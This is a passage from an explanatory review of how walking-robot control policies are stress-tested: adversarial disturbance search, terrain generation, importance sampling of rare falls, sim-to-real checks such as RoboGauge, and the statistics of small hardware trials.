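| Learned adversary | Chosen at every step from the robot's state | 100% |

The standard tests produced no falls in 1,000 trials. This result is consistent with a true fall rate of up to about 0.3 per cent under random pushes, and it gives no information about pushes chosen to cause a fall.

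People also struggled to find this weakness. The researchers gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the simulated robot. The volunteers used joysticks to push it and to change its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, after 4.0 to 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary restricted to five changes a second took 1.4 seconds.

The adversary's reward affected which failures it found. When Shi and colleagues used only the negative of the walking policy's reward, the adversary made the robot track its commands badly but didn't make it fall. A search for the lowest return can therefore miss the most serious failures, such as falls.

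### Small disturbances in combination

The second target was a much stronger policy, which the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves. The adversary could alter velocity commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, turning commands by up to 0.5 radians per second, and the robot's orientation estimate by up to 3 degrees. It could also apply up to 15 newtons of force at the feet. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to full strength.

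Within these bounds, no adversary limited to one type of disturbance (commands, orientation errors or forces) made the robot fall, but adversaries that could use any two types did. Even a sweep over pairs of axes could miss this kind of failure if it held both disturbances constant.

The adversary also used the surroundings. Near stairs, it turned the robot towards the edge before making it fall, but on flat ground it attacked without turning the robot first.

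The researchers replayed an attack on a real ANYmal, using only commands and orientation errors because they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. The robot lost its balance in both simulation and reality with errors of up to 3 degrees, but stayed up in both when they scaled the same attack down to 2 degrees. An adversary trained for the 2-degree limit might still have succeeded.

Learned controllers aren't the only ones with such weaknesses. The same method toppled a simulated Unitree A1 that used a conventional model-based controller.

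### Fixing one weakness and finding the next

Shi and colleagues also tested whether retraining removes a weakness or only moves it. In the experiment with the simple policy, the first adversary could push the robot to only one side. After it made the robot fall, the researchers retrained the walking policy against these attacks. A new adversary that could push to either side made the robot fall again, mainly by pushing it in the direction that the first adversary couldn't.

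A second experiment started with a policy trained with pushes only within 45 degrees of straight forwards or backwards. The first adversary toppled it with pushes to the left. After retraining, the policy resisted these better but remained vulnerable to pushes to the right, which a second adversary exploited. Another round of retraining improved its resistance on both sides.

The competition policy held up better after retraining. New adversaries could not make it fail, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the average tracking error on four terrains changed by at most 0.008 metres per second. This is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't prove that no weakness remains. Shi and colleagues note that each training run of an adversary tends to settle on one strategy. Changing the adversary's reward produced other failures, such as the trunk hitting a front leg.

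These experiments date from 2024, but later work on a humanoid found a similar pattern. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, added a cost for every step on which the adversary disturbs the robot, so that it also had to learn when to act. They tested it on policies for the Unitree G1, with random and learned disturbances drawn from the same range:

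| How the walking policy trained | Success under random disturbances (%) | Success under learned adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3 | 0.0 |
| Domain randomization | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Against an adversary | 97.4 | 95.7 |

Under random disturbances alone, the second and third policies look almost equally robust. The 95.7 per cent figure should be interpreted cautiously, because repeating the last stage of Shi and colleagues' test would require training a new adversary against the finished policy.

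In one example, the adversary applied no disturbances on flat ground, then made the humanoid fall with a few brief ones as it was about to climb stairs. A sweep that reports only an average success rate on stairs would not show that the robot is weakest at the transition.

### Searching over fixed conditions

Training an adversary takes time, and some conditions, such as the shape of the ground, stay fixed. Evolutionary search can explore many more of these conditions than a grid can. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park, 2025) builds each terrain from eight bumps or hollows with eight parameters each. A grid with only two values for each of the 64 parameters would have 2⁶⁴ terrains, or about 18 billion billion.

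Their search works like this:

1. Generate new terrains by varying the parameters of earlier ones.
2. Run the robot on each terrain 20 times from slightly different starts.
3. Classify the terrain by what went wrong: errors in forward, sideways or turning speed, hard footfalls, stumbles, or the pelvis hitting the ground.
4. Keep the terrain if it is the first with that mix of problems, or causes more trouble than the one already stored.
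5. Repeat.

The score favors terrains where the robot fails consistently, so one unlucky run has little effect. For the two-legged robot Cassie, the search ran about 4 million rollouts in eight hours on two graphics processors and kept 930 terrains. On one, a narrow platform, the robot consistently turned to one side, but only when the platform had a particular width. A hand-built set of test terrains could easily miss that width.

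When tests are slow and only a few can be run, Bayesian optimization can choose them better than a fixed grid. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This statistical model predicts the chance of failure at untested conditions and the uncertainty of each prediction. Each round adds three tests: one where the prediction is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. The method also favors conditions that are likely to occur in use.

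In a sweep over load and slope, this method would concentrate rollouts near the limits of what the robot can handle. Unlike bisection, it can also find separate failure regions. Moss and colleagues used it on a neural network that detects runways, varying the aircraft's distance and angle of approach. Fitting the method's model takes much more computation as tests accumulate, and the space gets harder to cover as axes are added, so the method is better suited to a handful of axes than to 64 terrain parameters.

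### Do improbable failures matter?

A search may find failures that the robot will almost never encounter. Realistic bounds on each disturbance help, but the whole sequence can still be unlikely. Suppose a fall requires ten disturbances in a row, each from a particular quarter of its range. Independent random disturbances would produce such a sequence about once in a million attempts.

Real disturbances aren't always independent of each other. Shi and colleagues measured orientation errors of almost 3 degrees on flat indoor ground, and such errors tend to grow when the robot slips or someone pushes it. The errors are then largest when the robot is least able to cope with them, so testing with independent noise would underestimate the risk.

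Researchers can use even an unlikely failure to measure a safety margin. Shi and colleagues trained adversaries with varying force limits, then lowered the limit until the robot stayed up. A policy trained with random pushes withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, and retraining it against an adversary increased its margin further. The measured margin is an upper bound on the true one, because a better adversary might succeed with less force.

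The margin still doesn't say how often the robot will fall. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of failure. The last two need a distribution p that gives the probability of each condition or sequence of conditions. Together with the sweep, this gives four questions:

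| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Grid | How does performance change as these conditions change? |
| Search for any failure | Does a failure exist within these bounds? |
| Search weighted by p | Which failure is most likely? |
| Sampling with p | How often will the robot fail? |

### Estimating the rate of rare falls

The direct way to estimate a failure rate is to draw conditions from p and count failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that estimating a failure probability of 10⁻ʳ with a 10 per cent error takes about 10ʳ⁺² samples. That many samples produce about 100 failures, and the relative error is roughly one over the square root of that number.

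Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing conditions from another distribution, q, that produces more failures, and then correcting for the difference:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ [p(cᵢ) / q(cᵢ)] fᵢ

Here cᵢ is the condition in rollout i, and fᵢ is 1 if the robot failed and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the rollout's weight. If a condition is ten times as common under q as it is in use, each rollout with that condition has a weight of one tenth.

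Suppose a robot carries a heavy load in 1 per cent of its runs and a light one in the rest. The experimenter runs 500 rollouts with each. The weights are 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 for heavy loads and 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 for light ones. If the robot falls in 100 of the heavy rollouts and none of the light ones, the estimated fall rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.2 per cent. The standard error is about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for 1,000 rollouts in which heavy loads appear at their actual rate of 1 per cent. Sampling at that rate would take about 55,000 rollouts to reach the same precision.

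A single fall with a light load would have added 1.98/1,000 and almost doubled the estimate. If q had excluded light loads, the estimate would have missed any falls they cause. In a test with three separate failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that a method that missed one region gave a biased estimate of the failure probability.

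*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by drawing a share α of the tests from the suspected failure region and the rest from p. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α is one half. The benefit depends on how well the suspected region matches the real one. For a simulated quadrotor with a failure rate of about 1.37 per cent, a million tests gave an upper bound of 1.38 per cent with importance sampling and 1.43 per cent without it. The suspected region didn't include all the failures.

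*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to a simulated Go2 robot on bumpy ground. A network scored how dangerous each of 10,000 possible bumps or hollows would be in the robot's current state, and the test chose dangerous ones more often. Failures included falls, hard collisions and getting stuck. The estimated failure rate was 3.58 in 10,000. At that rate, about 120,000 ordinary rollouts would have produced roughly 43 failures, while the importance-sampled rollouts produced at least 681.

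Because the ground changed during each rollout, the rollout's weight was the product of its weights at every step. Such products can vary so much that a few rollouts dominate the estimate. The effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW², measures this, where W is each rollout's weight. In a separate experiment by He and colleagues with a real robot arm, 50 weighted trials had an effective sample size of 12.4.

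Direct sampling may be simpler than importance sampling for failures as common as the Go2's. At the speed of Rudin and colleagues' simulation, 280,000 rollouts of 20 seconds would take about 38 minutes and produce around 100 failures. If the failure rate were one in a million, producing that many would take 100 million rollouts, or more than nine days, so importance sampling becomes more useful as failures become rarer.

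Either way, the failure rate depends on p. If the robot in the earlier example carried heavy loads in 5 per cent of its runs instead of 1 per cent, the weight of each heavy rollout would rise to 0.1. The same 100 falls would then give a failure rate of 1 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent.

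## Do simulated sweeps predict physical robots?

The one-axis-at-a-time sweep described earlier takes about two minutes on a graphics processor, but it would take a single real robot more than 80 hours of walking, not counting battery changes and falls. Almost all large sweeps are therefore done in simulation. A simulated sweep could misestimate the load at which a robot falls and still rank policies correctly, but recent hardware tests include cases where the simulated ranking was also wrong.

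### How a policy exploits its simulator

Training rewards whatever scores well in the simulator, including movements that work only because the simulator simplifies the physics. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) lists the simplifications in one training setup for the humanoid Apollo: no joint friction, no delay, and no limits on joint torque or speed. A payload sweep in such a simulator could overestimate the breakpoint, as with the unenforced torque limits described earlier.

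Delay causes similar trouble. If a command takes 20 milliseconds to reach a joint moving at 10 radians per second, the joint will have moved 0.2 radians since the policy chose the target, which changes the torque by 4 newton metres at a gain of 20. A policy trained without delay was not trained to compensate for this change.

Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show why wider randomization may not help. A simulated robot with altered physical parameters p moves as if it had its default parameters plus an extra torque:

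M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) + τ_contact = τ_policy + τ_extra(s; p)

The terms on the left cover inertia, effects of joint speed, gravity and ground forces, and s is the robot's state. The simulator's equations fix the form of τ_extra, so changing p can produce only certain extra torques. If the real robot has springy joints and the simulator has no parameter for joint springs, no training range will include that robot. A sweep has the same limit because it also changes only p.

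### A second simulator as a partial check

A policy that relies on a quirk of one simulator will probably do worse in another that computes contacts and motor behavior differently. Many researchers train in Isaac Gym, which simulates thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor, and then test in MuJoCo, which is slower but generally models contacts in more detail.

*SKooP* (2026) reports that setting rotor inertia to zero, the default in Isaac Gym, causes failure in MuJoCo. Rotor inertia is the resistance of a motor's spinning parts to changes in speed. With a small positive value in MuJoCo, none of the reported rollouts failed and errors in linear velocity were similar in both simulators, but the robot followed turning commands less accurately in MuJoCo.

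If performance drops in the second simulator, the policy may depend on details of the first. Good results in both are weaker evidence about how the policy will perform on a physical robot, because the two simulators may share an error. They often load the same description of the robot, so a wrong leg mass would appear in both, and both may treat the floor as almost rigid.

Choosing which simulator to trust is also hard. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) studied neural networks that predict how the robot ANYmal D will move. It took policies trained inside these networks and tested them in a separate MuJoCo model. In the larger test, which covered nineteen learned simulators, ranking them by prediction error one or eight steps ahead partly reversed their ranking by policy quality, so some simulators with smaller errors produced worse policies. The study's preregistered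 tests didn't settle whether any check predicts policy quality.

### How RoboGauge scores a policy

RoboGauge, discussed earlier for its search over terrain levels, is a systematic version of the second-simulator test. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2026, trained policies for the Unitree Go2 in Isaac Gym and tested them in MuJoCo.

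The suite has seven terrain settings: flat ground, waves, obstacles, and slopes and stairs in both directions. All except flat ground have ten levels, with stairs from 8 to 23 cm high and obstacles from 7 to 28 cm. According to the paper, the tests also vary payload, friction, delay and sensor noise. But its appendix lists only nine friction values, from 0.2 to 1.0, and the score averages over exactly nine conditions. Friction may therefore account for most of the variation apart from terrain.

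For each terrain and condition, the procedure is:

1. Find the highest level L that the policy can pass.
2. At that level, command top speeds, sudden stops and abrupt changes of direction.
3. Score eight aspects of the walking between 0 and 1: linear velocity, turning velocity, motor power, joint limits, sideways tilt, torque smoothness, and margins against tipping and slipping. Average the worst half of the results for each type of command, so that easy commands don't hide hard ones.
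4. Combine the eight scores m₁ to m₈ into a quality score Q.
5. Combine Q with the level.

The quality score is a weighted geometric mean:

Q = (m₁^w₁ × m₂^w₂ × … × m₈^w₈)^(1/(w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈))

Scores for completing the task have a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, and a zero on any score makes Q zero. If the task scores are the two for velocity, the weights add up to 10, and a policy that gets 0.1 for turning and 0.9 for everything else has a Q of 0.58. An ordinary weighted average would give 0.74.

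The score for one terrain and condition is

S = 0.09 (L − 1) + 0.19 Q

Perfect walking scores 1 at level 10 and 0.55 at level 5. Walking with a Q of 0.53 at level 6 also scores 0.55, so a policy can make up for a lower level by walking better. The final score averages S over the nine conditions and then over the seven terrains.

### Checking the scores with motion capture

*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* compared both simulators with a real Go2, using twelve motion-capture cameras to measure its speed on flat ground and 10 cm stairs. The velocity scores differed from the real ones by an average of 0.056 in MuJoCo and 0.088 in Isaac Gym. The differences for power and joint limits were 0.012 in MuJoCo and 0.033 in Isaac Gym, and those for tilt and smoothness were 0.012 and 0.038.

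Some of the clearest differences were on the stairs:

| Score on stairs | Real robot | MuJoCo | Isaac Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Turning velocity | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Motor power | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Torque smoothness | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Isaac Gym overestimated all four scores, and its turning score was more than twice the real one. Isaac Gym was closer than MuJoCo on linear velocity, both in this test and on average (0.022 against 0.087). MuJoCo underestimated the linear velocity score by 0.08 to 0.10 in every test. Such a steady offset would barely affect how policies rank if it were the same for all of them, but the comparison tested only one policy.

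The researchers picked that policy because it did well in training but much worse on the robot. That choice makes it a good test of whether MuJoCo can expose a bad policy, but it probably overstates how large Isaac Gym's errors would be for a typical policy.

### Does the ranking hold on hardware?

The paper's own policy uses a mixture of experts (MoE), in which one network blends the outputs of several others that estimate the context. CTS, HIM and DreamWaQ are earlier methods that also control walking without cameras. The hardware tests included the Go2's built-in controller, which has no published RoboGauge score.

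| Policy | RoboGauge score | Sideways pulls | Slippery stairs | 30 cm obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoE | 0.671 | 18/20 | 85/85 | 17/20 |
| CTS | 0.579 | 11/20 | 18/85 | 0/20 |
| HIM | 0.538 | 8/20 | 24/85 | 0/20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7/20 | 12/85 | 0/20 |
| Built-in | – | 5/20 | 85/85 | 0/20 |

RoboGauge ranked the four scored policies in the same order as their success rates under sudden sideways pulls of 80 to 100 newtons, although pulls aren't among the disturbances it lists. A random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching. However, only the MoE policy's lead is clear. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 11 for the next policy (p = 0.03). The other three policies, with 11, 8 and 7 successes, are too close to rank with so few trials.

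On the stairs, CTS and HIM swap places relative to the simulated ranking. A random order would match that ranking at least this closely one time in six. The 85 also appear to be steps climbed rather than separate trials, since the paper mentions the time taken to complete "the 85 steps". Steps in one climb aren't independent, so a single slip could explain the difference between 18 and 24. The three earlier methods failed every time on the obstacle test, so it can't rank them.

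The built-in controller did worst in the pull tests and tied for best on the stairs. No single score could reproduce both rankings, so a buyer would still need separate results for each kind of test.

The ranking is also weaker evidence about methods than about these policies, because the researchers kept the best of three training runs by RoboGauge score. They also used the score to judge changes to their training, and those changes raised the peak score by 11 per cent. A second simulator used this way gradually becomes part of training, and policies may end up suited to its quirks too.

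A stricter test would compare levels as well as ranks. Each step of the real stairs was 15.5 cm high, between RoboGauge's levels 3 and 4. The three earlier methods averaged levels of about 6 to 7 over all terrains, yet did badly on these stairs. Their simulated levels on stairs with similar friction would show whether RoboGauge predicted their poor performance.

### When the training simulator gets the order wrong

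*TransCurriculum* (Mishra, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of making training gradually harder for the Unitree Go1. One raised only the commanded speed, another also varied friction and payload, and the third added terrain. The resulting policies reached top speeds of 6.3, 6.0 and 5.8 metres per second respectively in the simulator. On the real robot, at a command of 5 metres per second, they reached 3.65, 3.85 and 4.1, so choosing the fastest policy in the simulator would have meant choosing the slowest on hardware. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated speeds came from a higher command.

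Cha and colleagues found a reversal in robustness. They trained the humanoid TOCABI (1.8 metres tall, about 100 kg) with three methods: domain randomization, an existing alternative called ERFI, and a new method. ERFI adds random forces at the joints. The new method adds torques from a small neural network whose inputs include the robot's motion and ground contacts. This network is not trained. It gets new random weights at the start of each rollout, so each rollout has a different, complicated error in its physics. The added torques can reach 50 newton metres, and half the simulated robots train without them.

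| Test | Domain randomization | ERFI | Network torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym, standard ranges | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Isaac Gym, wider ranges | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
| MuJoCo, soft rough ground and altered feet | All three fell | Two of three fell | None fell |
| Real robot, soft mat and added weight | All failed | Some failed | None failed |

Only the domain-randomized policies had trained on the standard ranges. They beat ERFI by about 12 percentage points in both Isaac Gym tests. In MuJoCo, all three domain-randomized policies fell within 6 seconds, while the three ERFI policies lasted 12 seconds, 52 seconds and the full minute. ERFI also did better than domain randomization on the real robot.

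MuJoCo's physics engine may not be the only reason its predictions were better. The MuJoCo test deliberately included softer ground, which the Isaac Gym sweep didn't, and used a walking speed of 0.8 metres per second, compared with 0.4 in the other tests. A sweep in a second simulator is most useful when it adds conditions that the training simulator can't represent or that the first sweep left out.

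For the hardware test, the researchers fitted different feet that added 3 kg to each leg, mounted extra batteries of about 3 kg each on the body, and had the robot walk across a gym mat 6 cm thick. They tested policies from several training runs of each method, which few hardware studies do. On the ordinary laboratory floor, policies from all three methods followed commands about equally well. The mat test combined the extra weight with the soft ground, so we can't tell which change caused the falls. With three policies per method, even if all three from one method succeeded and all three from another failed, the two-sided p-value would be 0.1.

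### Half an hour of data with a heavy load

*Beyond Domain Randomization* directly compares MuJoCo with hardware. The robot was a TRON 1, a 19 kg biped with point feet. The nominal policy had trained with −1 to 3 kg of added mass. The tests added 15 kg or put the robot on a plastic sheet coated with oil.

| Condition | Policy | Success in MuJoCo | Success on robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kg added | Nominal | 3% | 0/5 |
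| 15 kg added | Adapted | 97% | 4/5 |
| Slippery ground | Nominal | 54% | 0/5 |
| Slippery ground | Adapted | 99% | 5/5 |

MuJoCo predicted the nominal policy's failure under the load, but not on slippery ground, where the policy scored 54 per cent in simulation and failed all five physical trials. A policy that succeeds 54 per cent of the time would fail five trials in a row only about 2 per cent of the time. The oiled sheet may have been more slippery than the simulated ground, which had a friction coefficient of 0.25. The two scores also measure different things, since the simulated one is the share of 10-second segments without a failure.

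The adapted rows compare different policies in simulation and on the robot. For each policy, the researchers collected about 30 minutes of data in the target condition, either in MuJoCo or on the robot. They used the data to adjust a neural network that predicts the robot's next state, then continued training the nominal policy with PPO, using this network as the simulator.

A learned simulator is easy to exploit because its predictions can be badly wrong for movements missing from its training data. When trained on data from a single policy, the simulator network predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed immediately in the physics simulator. Collecting the same amount of data from 320 policies instead of one raised the final policy's normalized return from 0.15 to 0.90.

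Two other precautions helped. The network makes several predictions at once, and the reward includes a penalty when they disagree. In simulated tests on slippery ground, removing this penalty lowered the success rate from 93.6 to 77.6 per cent. The second precaution was to limit training rollouts inside the network to 2 seconds. Extending them to 20 seconds cut the success rate to 12.6 per cent, probably because small prediction errors built up.

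The hardware results show that adaptation greatly improved the nominal policy, but not that a learned simulator was necessary, because the researchers didn't test a simpler method on the robot. That method estimated the added mass from the same data and trained a policy in an ordinary simulator with that mass. In MuJoCo, it succeeded in 96 per cent of segments with the 15 kg load, almost the same as the adapted policy. It never succeeded on slippery ground, because it estimated the friction coefficient as 0.89 instead of 0.25.

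### What five successes can show

A policy with a true success rate p succeeds n times in a row with probability pⁿ. The lower end of a 95 per cent interval after n straight successes is the rate at which this probability is 2.5 per cent:

lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

For five successes this gives 48 per cent, and for fifteen it gives 78 per cent. Results that include failures need a longer calculation with the binomial distribution:

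| Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 to 52% |
| 4 of 5 | 28 to 99% |
| 5 of 5 | 48 to 100% |
| 15 of 15 | 78 to 100% |
| 11 of 20 | 32 to 77% |
| 18 of 20 | 68 to 99% |

About 35 successes without a failure are needed to raise the lower limit to 90 per cent, and about 367 to raise it to 99 per cent. Pooling conditions can make a result look more precise than it is. GRAM's fifteen successes came from three conditions with five trials each, so the lower limit for each condition is 48 per cent.

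Large differences are easier to establish than precise success rates. Five successes in five trials against none in five gives a p-value of 0.008. For the TRON 1 with 15 kg, four successes in five against none in five gives 0.048. Smaller differences need far more trials. Distinguishing success rates of 90 and 70 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 62 trials per policy. Mishra and colleagues' robot succeeded in 90 per cent of trials on carpet and 50 per cent on broken rocks, but with ten trials on each surface the p-value is 0.14.

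### Keeping hardware trials comparable

These calculations assume that conditions stay the same throughout the experiment. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, describe how easily this assumption can fail. A policy controlling two robot arms folded a shirt in 13 of 20 trials. After people reorganized the laboratory, the same policy failed all eight trials from the same starting positions. If the researchers had tested one policy before the change and a competitor after it, they might have attributed the difference in results to the policies.

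They recommend alternating between policies within a session, without telling the evaluator which one is running. For walking robots, it is sensible to randomize the order too, because batteries drain, motors warm up, and feet wipe oil off a slippery surface, so a policy that always goes first faces different conditions from one that always goes second. A simple way to do this is to run the policies in pairs and toss a coin for the order within each pair.

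Blind scoring matters because observers can disagree about whether a robot succeeded. Three of Kress-Gazit and colleagues watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two called it a failure and one a success. The group advises writing detailed criteria in advance and having someone other than the policy's designer do the scoring. A payload test would need to specify, for example, whether a robot that stumbles onto one knee and recovers has fallen.

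They also recommend recording partial success. One policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials of a pancake-flipping task, but it flipped the pancake every time and usually failed when picking it up afterwards. For a walking robot, this would mean recording how far it got and what it was doing when it fell.

### Stopping when the result is clear

Every fall can damage the robot, so experimenters have good reason to stop once one policy is clearly better. But an ordinary significance test is valid only if the data are tested once. For roughly normal scores, testing at the 5 per cent level at five evenly spaced points during the experiment gives about a 14 per cent chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist.

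*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test that accounts for repeated checks of the results during an experiment. The experimenter sets the acceptable risk of a false result and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, the number of successes for each policy determines whether to stop or continue. STEP spreads the allowed risk evenly over all possible stopping points, then makes the set of results that justify stopping as large as that risk permits.

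In a towel-folding task, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56 and 92 per cent of 50 trials. STEP could have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials set in advance. When the success rates were 59 and 68 per cent, STEP reached no decision after 100 trials, which is a useful sign that the data can't yet support a claim either way.

Sequential tests can also use graded scores, such as the distance covered before a fall. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that this approach needed up to 50 per cent fewer trials on hardware and up to 70 per cent fewer in simulation. The researcher still needs to choose the score before the trials begin.

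### Standard physical tests

Standard tests would let laboratories compare hardware results directly, but few exist for legged robots. The page for *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems*, part of the international standards organization ASTM, lists no active standards and one proposal. That proposal, *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (ASTM, June 2023), aims to measure how well a robot can walk without falling over.

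Pushing a robot by hand isn't repeatable enough to test whether simulated results predict its behavior. Robotics 24/7 quoted a speaker's concern that one tester may push harder than the next, with no agreed way to measure the force or keep it consistent. A standard push test would need to specify at least the force, its duration and direction, where it acts on the body, and when in the robot's stride it begins.

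Response robots, which people drive remotely, already have a standard test terrain of continuous ramps tilted forwards and sideways. iTeh's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Response Robot Mobility* describes it as a test of traction, rollover and the operator's awareness of the robot's surroundings. A researcher could use the same ramps to test a walking policy, but would need to fix the commands in advance so that the result doesn't depend on the driver's skill.
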